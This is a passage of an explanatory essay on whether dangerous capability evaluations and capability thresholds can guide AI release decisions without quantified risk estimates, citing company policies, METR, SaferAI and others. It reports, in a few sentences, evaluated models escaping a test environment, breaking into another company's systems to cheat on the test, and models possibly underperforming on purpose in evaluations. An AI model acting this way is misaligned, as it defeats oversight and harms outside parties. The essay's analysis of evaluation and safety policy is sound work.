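# Whether dangerous capability evaluations should guide decisions without risk estimates

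## Evaluations, thresholds and risk estimates

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a critical computer system. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and many have published policies that tie the results to safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as filtering the model's outputs, limiting who may use it, or protecting its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) from theft. A risk estimate, by contrast, states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, as a figure, a range or a category. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether evaluations are enough to act on, or whether a developer must also produce and defend a risk estimate.

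The disagreement matters most when a model scores well on the tests but its effect on risk is unclear. Suppose a new model passes most of its developer's biology tests. Nobody at the company can say whether the model has made a biological attack twice as likely, very slightly more likely, or no more likely. The company must still decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a similar decision in July 2026, when it considered whether Claude Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes this as "difficult to say with full confidence". Because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as having this ability, the company treated Opus 5 the same way.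 It applied classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can get an exemption from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. It then judged the remaining catastrophic risk to be "low but still not negligible", but gave no probability for this in its summary of findings. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company had followed the same course in May 2025, when it could not rule out this kind of help from Claude Opus 4 and released the model under stricter protections.

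A rule of this sort is a precautionary trigger, which adds safeguards once an evaluation can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, without estimating the probability of harm. The safeguards can differ between users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company released one model in two forms in September 2026 and gave the general-use form extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

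### From a test score to a harm

Knowledge tests require the fewest resources of any evaluation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes several. They include LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge that a malicious actor might want. Developers can run such tests within days and compare the scores with those of older models. Agent tasks are more demanding. The tester gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice computer network, and checks whether it succeeds without human guidance. For both kinds of test, developers often use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals.

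An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's chance of completing a harmful task, so it needs a control group that works without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. The Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, listed no such trial for the other six companies in its comparison.

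Even a well-run trial of this kind measures only the quality of a plan. For the plan to cause harm, someone with access to the model must want to carry it out. The model's help must add something to the skills, money and equipment that person already has. The developer's safeguards must also fail, and the remaining steps of the attack, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, must succeed. The number of people hurt then depends on the weapon and the public response. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), which Carter Musheno wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the actor as central because the same model can create very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme.

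Two results that Musheno compares show how much can change between one link of this chain and the next. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The laboratory result offers limited reassurance because the trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and may have been too small to detect a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar warning about negative results in general. It also warns that trials can lead researchers to overestimate risk, because supplying participants with a laboratory, materials and a clear goal removes obstacles that would stop many attackers.

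The figure of 4.7 also needs care because it is a ratio of odds, so the success rate it implies depends on the control group's success rate. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 4.5% if 1% of control participants would have succeeded, and about 82% if half would have.

Risk combines likelihood with severity, so an estimate has to fill in every link. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their probability of success in real conditions. In a simple form, with everything else held fixed:

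added attacks per year = N × a × (s₁ − s₀)

Here N is the number of people who could make an attempt, a is the share of them who try in a given year, and s₀ and s₁ are their chances of success without and with the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 capable people and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 4%. If one in 10,000 of them tries each year, the model adds 0.003 successful attacks a year, roughly one every 330 years. If one in 100 tries, it adds 0.3 a year, roughly one every three years. The uplift is the same in both cases, and no test of the model could distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in how many people intend harm. The result is then multiplied by severity, which may also be uncertain by a large factor. Safeguards reduce s₁ or the number of people who can use the dangerous capability at all. The risk that remains after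 safeguards is the residual risk.

The conditions that must be met before a dangerous capability causes harm also vary by field. A cyberattack requires no pathogen or laboratory, and sometimes no malicious person. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the incident as a case in which models went most of the way to a harmful outcome autonomously. A high score in cybersecurity therefore leaves fewer conditions to be met than a high score in biology, so the two scores should change beliefs about real-world risk by different amounts.

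### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a developer will take further action. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish thresholds by whether the developer has to measure computing power, capability or risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same division.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Some developers let models trained with fewer than a set number of arithmetical operations skip the full assessment, unless a model has a worrying speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training begins. But compute thresholds are useful chiefly as a first filter, because a small model can be dangerous, as the exception for biological models shows,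 and a large one can be harmless.

A capability threshold is a level of model capability, set in advance, that calls for further safeguards. One example is the ability that Anthropic could not confidently confirm or deny in Opus 5, which the company labels CB-1 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first published the RSP, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk, in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not. Once a developer has put the safeguards for a threshold in place, it has less reason to find out exactly where a model stands relative to that threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the precise answer then becomes "less consequential". *Review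 of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, notes that the company's testing now focuses on help to experts because it already treats several models as able to help novices.

A risk threshold, also called a risk tolerance, is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. The usual example comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit. An equivalent for AI might cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than a given number of people. To apply such a limit, a developer needs a risk estimate to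 compare with it. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on long records of failures and on failure modes they understand well, but AI developers have little of either.

Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, and risk is closer still, but each is harder to measure than the last. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for this reason, and reports that they are the most common kind in company policies. Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds as the main basis for decisions but use risk thresholds to help set them. Participants at the OECD meeting said that any such scheme faces the difficulty of translating between a limit on risk and a level of capability. In the equation above, for example, a single capability level can correspond to yearly risks that differ by a factor of one hundred.

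### What the Seoul commitments left open

Governments and companies could choose between these approaches at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK and South Korean governments announced there that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

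Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in its archive of AI policy documents, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and say how it will keep risks within the thresholds. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The closing paragraph allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, so a company could comply fully without estimating a probability.

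The commitments' wording suits risk thresholds better than capability thresholds. Companies promise to proceed only if they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". An output filter or a limit on access leaves the underlying model as capable as it was, so such safeguards cannot bring a model back under a capability threshold it has crossed. For a capability threshold, the promise makes sense only if the capability stands for some level of risk that the safeguards can reduce. The commitments do not ask companies to state that level as a number.

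Governments have also combined risk thresholds with judgements about capabilities. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", which would include agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation.

Companies have mostly chosen not to state risk tolerances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies against risk management criteria, gives every provider less than 25% for defining risk tolerances and finds that thresholds often rest on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". These scores are good evidence that quantified tolerances are rare, but they cannot show that safeguards are worse without them, because the criteria assume that defining a tolerance is part of good practice.

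### Three claims that need separate support

Defences of this practice tend to conflate three claims: that risk estimates for AI are unreliable, that developers can make decisions without them, and that decisions made without them involve no judgment about risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

The reliability of risk estimates is an empirical question, and the answer may change as data accumulate. The Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures and the difficulty of modelling how technology and society interact. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) adds that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. That worry is sound, but it applies to capability thresholds too, since a company can test half-heartedly to stay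 below one. At the OECD meeting, some participants also objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss risk thresholds for it. Estimates may also be better in some areas than in others. Cybercrime has a record of past cases, while nobody has comparable experience of highly autonomous AI.

Even if risk estimates are unreliable, it does not follow that developers can decide well without them, since a weak estimate may still be better than none. A developer with good estimates might also prefer a capability trigger, because it is quicker to apply and because outsiders, including governments, can run the same tests. Developers can decide without risk estimates, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, but it still has to be shown that such decisions are good. The Frontier Model Forum claims only that capability thresholds can "inform" judgments about safety while risk estimates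 remain uncertain.

Decisions guided by capability evaluations without risk estimates still involve judgments about risk, as the industry's own descriptions suggest. The Frontier Model Forum defines capability thresholds as capabilities at which a model, without mitigation, may pose "unacceptable levels of risk", so someone has to decide what is unacceptable. Ruling out a danger also requires a judgment about risk. When a novice using a model performs well below expert level, developers may conclude that an important barrier to an attack remains. The Forum acknowledges in its account of capability assessments that this reasoning assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which the test cannot establish. Developers can express such judgments in words as well as numbers. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the help the model would give would-be weapon makers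 as "limited" and noted its uncertainty.

Setting a numerical threshold also involves a value judgment. Participants at the OECD meeting saw every threshold as an answer to "how safe is safe enough?", and the meeting's summary warns that quantification can conceal that judgment. For example, somebody had to decide that one in a billion per flight-hour was rare enough, even though the threshold looks like an engineering result.

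## The case for using evaluations as precautionary triggers

Defenders of precautionary triggers agree that safeguards are meant to reduce risk, but argue that a developer can decide in advance which test results will lead to which safeguards. They often call such a rule an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

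The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit that designs dangerous capability evaluations. METR proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections and at what point continuing would be too dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the proposal, explained the general form of the rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

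### From a threat model to a safeguard

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. Karnofsky describes one in which a model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and few of those would want to. A model that advised as well as an expert would give any determined user that expertise.

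The developer then chooses the capability that would make this possible, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The 10% is the chance that someone who tries will succeed, not the likelihood of an attack.

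Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices make and release real weapons. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes cheaper, indirect substitutes. Researchers could give novices laboratory tasks using a harmless pathogen that is about as hard to work with as a dangerous one. They could also have a human expert play the model and answer novices' questions over a messaging service, then use the transcripts to check whether a real model answers as well. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous capability.

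A low score is informative only if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They may try different prompts, give the model tools or train it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that seven of the twelve company policies published by December 2025 include a stated intention to do elicitation.

Developers usually try to rule a capability out in stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They first compare the new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant tests, they can stop there. Otherwise they test the model on bottlenecks, the steps that experts believe hold attackers back, such as those that require laboratory skill. If the model could help a novice past those steps, the developer can add precautionary safeguards or simulate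 a large part of the attack with and without the model. The Forum notes that such simulations can also help quantify risk.

When the developer cannot rule out the capability, it must apply the safeguards. In Karnofsky's example, it may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice, and it must make theft of the weights by terrorists highly unlikely. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

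Company policies typically add another check before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this check as a decision about whether the safeguards have made deployment or further training acceptable. A test result can therefore trigger safeguards without a risk estimate, but the later decision to release the model still depends on a judgment of residual risk.

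### Why developers need a safety margin

A developer that waits for clear proof of a dangerous capability may get that proof too late. Tests can miss capabilities, a model can improve between tests as people find better ways to use it, and safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky therefore recommends a "buffer", so that the developer acts when easier tests suggest the capability is near.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show why mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and treat the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. In their model, tests can miss a capability but cannot detect one that is absent, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, their formula implies:

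chance that the alarm has gone off in time = 1 − e^(−r × m)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests and m is the safety margin, how far below the dangerous level the developer sets the alarm. With no margin, the chance is zero at the moment the model becomes dangerous. The chance is about 63% when r × m is 1 and about 95% when r × m is 3. If the tests are half as sensitive, the developer needs twice the margin for the same chance.

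Nobody knows r with any precision, and a wide margin leads developers to restrict some models that lack the dangerous capability, which may deprive people of useful work in medicine or security. METR worried in 2023 about tests that "constantly sound false alarms".

A margin also helps only if lesser capabilities appear before dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers have no good grounds for assuming this. The gap may be so small that a model crosses it between two tests. The two kinds of capability may also arise together, for instance from one improvement in how people use the model, in which case early-warning tests would fail.

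Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more optimistic. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they assume that capabilities will not jump sharply while computing power and research effort grow gradually. They acknowledge that progress could still become very fast in calendar time, which would leave developers less time to respond. A developer that relies on a safety margin therefore has to test often enough to keep up with that progress.

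### Measuring capability instead of risk

The most common argument for triggers is that capability is easier to measure than risk. This comparison is hard to dispute, since an estimate of misuse risk includes the errors in the capability tests and adds others. The Frontier Model Forum reports that risk estimates for frontier AI are still mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from expert opinion.

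Capability can still be hard to measure. A developer can easily score a model on a biology test, but the threshold concerns whether a novice could make a weapon. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) warns that easy tests will stop providing reassurance as models improve. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show whether it did. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and act accordingly.

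Developers were running short of hard tests by early 2025. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), described AI research tasks designed to take human experts eight hours. Models performed about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter concluded that it was becoming harder to argue, for almost any threat, that models were incapable of it.

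Developers also need a view of risk to decide which capabilities to test for. Karnofsky would ideally have safeguards prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Since threat modelling was not yet good enough for such a calculation, he looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion. He accepts that judgments about likelihood and risk tolerance will always play a large part. A developer using triggers thus makes a rough judgment of risk when it sets a threshold, then applies that threshold to many models. This saves much work, but an error in that judgment affects every later decision until someone revises the threshold.

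### Agreement despite different forecasts

METR designed its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Painter similarly argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off should not object to a conditional rule, because it will never require safeguards if they are right, and the developer will have a plan if they are wrong.

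To see how far this works, it helps to split the probability of a catastrophe from a given capability into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that models will gain a dangerous capability within three years, while another thinks there is a 1% chance. Both think that a model with the capability and no safeguards would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. Their overall risk estimates are therefore 4.5% and 0.05%. They can still support the same rule requiring safeguards once a model has the capability, because they agree about the danger at that point.

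Now suppose that both advisers expect the capability to arrive, but one puts the chance of catastrophe once it does at 5% and the other at one in 100,000. The second adviser may think that the difficulty of laboratory work, rather than a lack of knowledge, stops most attackers. A conditional rule doesn't settle this disagreement. The second adviser will object to burdensome safeguards as soon as the trigger applies, which, with a safety margin, may be before the capability arrives. People can agree on a rule without sharing a forecast of when capabilities will arrive, but they need to agree on which capability is dangerous enough to act on and which safeguards are justified.

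Companies often raised these points with Painter's team. They asked whether the tests measured an increase in danger beyond what an internet search already allowed, and whether the proposed security was commercially viable. One person told Painter that a company of 30 people might have to halt its research and move the entire team onto security.

There is substantial agreement that the rule should take the form of a capability threshold. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it reviewed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the same review, requires companies to define risk tiers by model capability and lets them add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In biology there is also some agreement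 on substance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold.

The details still differ in ways that could change a decision. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's compares a model with the tools available now. As AI tools spread, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Microsoft's. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparisons with current tools can produce "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little danger but the total keeps growing. In cybersecurity, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes setting thresholds and developing safeguards as challenging.

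### Preparing early and acting in time

A company that has promised to stop until its safeguards are ready has a reason to build them early, because unfinished safeguards could hold up its next model. It can forecast when its models will reach the threshold and hire accordingly. Without such a promise, Painter argues, a company's leaders tend to see model development as essential and safety work as optional. He says he has seen companies put more staff and money into security because of such promises. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for its next set of safeguards.

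Both accounts come from organisations that helped to create or adopt these policies, and neither includes a comparison with companies that made no promise. The effect is still plausible, but it comes mainly from the promise to stop, and a company could make the same promise about a limit on estimated risk. Engineers can plan for a capability threshold more easily than for a risk limit, because they can track test scores from one model to the next.

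The effect also weakens if managers doubt that the company would stop. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. METR's own 2023 proposal made an exception, allowing a company to continue if it judged the risks from its rivals' progress unacceptably high, had exhausted other ways of preventing them, and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

The last main argument is that waiting for a reliable risk estimate means acting too late. For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then tighten the safeguards. This fails for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the first case could be the catastrophe. Developers must therefore prepare on limited evidence, even though precautions chosen this way are more likely to prove unnecessary or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call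 this the "evidence dilemma" and compare it to the Manhattan Project, when scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison supports acting before harm occurs, but the physicists had a theory from which they could calculate the answer, and nobody has an equivalent theory of what an AI model can do.

Karnofsky adds that thorough research on thresholds could take years, during which capabilities might advance quickly. He argues that companies don't wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before building larger models, so they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards. This is a convincing argument against postponing safeguards until risk estimates are reliable, but much less so against publishing a rough estimate alongside them, since a developer can produce one without delaying the safeguards.

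### Ruling out a capability takes far more evidence

A developer can use a precautionary trigger while the science of evaluation is still immature, mainly because the trigger requires little proof. The developer only has to report that the model did too well on the easier tests for those tests to rule out a dangerous capability. It does not have to show that a novice could make a weapon with the model, or that anyone would try.

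Showing that a model lacks a capability requires much stronger evidence than showing that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that tests establish only the least a model can do, so a model that fails a test may still have the capability. On one cybersecurity benchmark, researchers first found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the flaws, which were all of a common type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them with a single attempt and all of them with several.

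A developer who wants to rule out a capability has to defend several assumptions, and the conclusion may be wrong if any one of them is. The tests must cover the routes attackers might take, and a model that fails them must also be unable to do the dangerous task. Testers must draw at least as much capability out of the model as attackers could. Improvements in tools or training must not give the model the capability before the next round of tests. The model must also not have underperformed on purpose, which Barnett and Thiergart consider a real possibility for advanced systems.

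For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle rule out dangerous capabilities, because testers only have to outperform attackers. Developers can study versions of the model that refuse nothing and can train it specifically for the dangerous task. They keep this advantage only while the weights are secure, and it may be enough against amateurs but not against a state. For models that act on their own, Barnett and Thiergart see no reliable way to rule out dangerous capabilities at present, since a model might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit. They conclude that evaluations should not be the only basis for triggering precautions, because a low score does not prove a model is safe, but they still recommend "conservative red lines" that would halt development when a test indicates danger.

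This objection now applies to higher capability thresholds than it did in 2024. Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models are unable to help novices with known weapons, so for that threshold it does not need the evidence that Barnett and Thiergart consider unobtainable. But for Claude Opus 5 it still had to rule out higher thresholds such as CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Barnett and Thiergart's concern about autonomous models also looks stronger after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The harm occurred during an evaluation, so a safeguard that depended on the result would have come too late.

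Painter expected companies to stop arguing that their models were incapable of harm and start arguing that their controls would prevent it. That change makes safeguards central, and evaluating them raises the question of risk again. Shah and colleagues report that testers can measure how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

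Karnofsky acknowledges that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A rule that required certainty would therefore trigger precautions for every model, including many harmless ones. Test results don't determine how much evidence is enough to clear a model, so each developer has to decide.

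## The case for explicit, quantified risk tolerances

Critics of precautionary triggers want developers to make that decision openly and express it as a number. Under their proposal, someone sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given harm per year, and a developer may proceed only while its estimate of the remaining risk stays below that limit. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, has worked out the proposal in detail. Three researchers writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a similar demand from a much more pessimistic starting point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges several leading companies to move toward this approach.

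### What critics think capability thresholds conceal

In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argues for explicit risk tolerances by describing a conversation it says it has often encountered. Two people disagree about ASL-3, a tier of safeguards that Anthropic's RSP tied to a level of dangerous capability. One thinks the tier is too dangerous, because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people and is quite likely even with the planned safeguards. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, arguing that it could not go much lower and that doing nothing would be at least as risky. They disagree about how likely the attack is and how much risk to accept, which evaluations alone cannot settle. SaferAI concludes that a company picks a risk tolerance whenever it sets a capability threshold, whether or not it realises this.

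The practical complaint is that outsiders cannot challenge a judgment they cannot see. SaferAI suspects that some companies already estimate risk privately and withhold the results because numbers seem unserious. It offers no evidence for this, but it is reasonable to worry that a private estimate may rest on only a few experts and a few kinds of attack, and that a company racing its competitors has a motive to keep the estimate low.

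SaferAI also expects risk estimation to improve the tests. To put a probability on an attack, a developer has to specify who would attempt it, which steps they would take and where the model would help. Those details show which capabilities to test for. Regulators could also set a limit on harm once, whereas capability thresholds and the matching safeguards need revision as the technology changes.

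Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which MIRI published as their own view. The essay reviewed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the five stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set up a process for producing probabilities. The companies have since revised all five policies.

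One of their examples is persuasion. Anthropic's policy said that the company did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues say that Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the risk of catastrophe from such models was below some stated percentage. Without an estimate, the company was in effect treating a danger it did not understand as small enough to ignore, which is the unreasonable confidence their title refers to.

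They ask each company to publish the total risk it expects to run, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it will accept. They also want each company to state how likely its tests are to raise false alarms or miss real dangers, state what balance between those errors it will accept, and explain every figure. They say the figures should have wide uncertainty where understanding is poor, and that developers should "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess". They respond to the objection that people would dispute the numbers by saying that this is largely why they want them.

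The authors expect honest figures to show that continued development is reckless, but their demand that companies publish and defend risk figures does not depend on that forecast. A company that thinks its risks are small could publish small numbers and defend them. The authors also want companies to count dangers that nobody has thought of, which is harder because analyzing particular attacks cannot produce that figure. Outsiders could see the figure and compare it between companies, but they would have little evidence for correcting it.

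### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's procedure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It starts from the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would prefer to state this as probability multiplied by severity, over a fixed period. While severity remains hard to measure, they would accept a harm described in words with a probability attached, such as a yearly ceiling of 10% on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Many people would find 10% far too high, and publishing the figure lets them object.

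Campos and colleagues think regulators should choose the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, in their view, developers should set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

The next step is a risk model, which breaks each route to harm into stages and estimates the probability of each stage. Experts would provide much of the input. In one suggested exercise, specialists would identify the cybersecurity tasks an AI model must be able to do before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form a test whose scores, unlike ordinary benchmark scores, can be linked to a specific change in real-world risk.

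The developer uses the risk model to derive pairs of limits. Each pair specifies a level of capability and how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches it. The paper calls the underlying measurements key risk indicators and key control indicators. The pairs have the same if-then form as Karnofsky's rule, but the developer has to show that each pair keeps risk within the tolerance.

A short example, in which every number is invented, shows the arithmetic. A regulator decides that one company's models may add at most a 0.1% chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The company's risk model assumes two serious attempts a year by people who would use its AI. Experts judge that a model scoring 60% on a set of laboratory planning tasks would raise each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point. For small risks:

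residual risk ≈ attempts per year × added chance of success × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

Without safeguards, the added risk is about 2% a year, or twenty times the limit, so the safeguards must stop at least 19 in 20 attempts. The table also covers a more capable model, and the original model in a world with more attackers.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Yearly risk without safeguards | Attempts the safeguards may let through |
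|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scoring 60% | 2 | 1 point | about 2% | 1 in 20 |
| Model scoring 80% | 2 | 4 points | about 8% | 1 in 80 |
| Model scoring 60%, more attackers | 10 | 1 point | about 10% | 1 in 100 |

Suppose the company builds the model that scores 80%, and its testers get past the safeguards in one attempt out of 40. Residual risk is then about 0.2% a year, twice the limit. Under SaferAI's rule, the company must pause development until its safeguards are good enough.

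Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect developers mostly to solve for capability, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. If the company in the example could never stop more than 19 attempts in 20, it could not go beyond the model that scores 60%.

A developer can also treat the tolerance as a budget to divide among different risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that a developer that wanted to build a strong coding model could accept more cyber risk, but would then have to accept less risk from other dangers. The paper gives its own fictional rule, in which a model that scores 60% on the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark requires a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. It acknowledges in a footnote that such links are hard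 to establish with current methods. In the invented example, changing only the number of attempts, which experts would have to estimate, changes the safeguard requirement fivefold.

Limiting each company's risk does not limit the total. If ten companies each used up a 0.1% annual allowance, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 1% a year. A regulator therefore has good reason to set the tolerance for the whole industry and then divide it among companies. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) raises the related problem that several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it in combination.

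Kasirzadeh also doubts that numbers remove arbitrariness. Anthropic's first RSP defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without rigorously justifying those figures. Whoever chooses between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths as the threshold has power over how society values human life, and a company could lobby for the higher number so that its system counts as less risky. Companies can lobby over capability thresholds too, but everyone can see when a published number is raised, while few outsiders would notice a slightly more generous reading of "meaningful uplift".

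### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of quantified tolerances point out that other dangerous industries already use them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan look to nuclear energy and aviation for lessons that could apply to AI.

The US aviation limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains how regulators chose the figure. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally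 among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

Manufacturers apply the limit at the design stage. They estimate the probability of each catastrophic failure from what is known about the parts, and redesign the system or add a backup if that probability is too high. Although this is the best-known numerical limit in any industry, regulators do not rely on it alone. Under current rules, manufacturers must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

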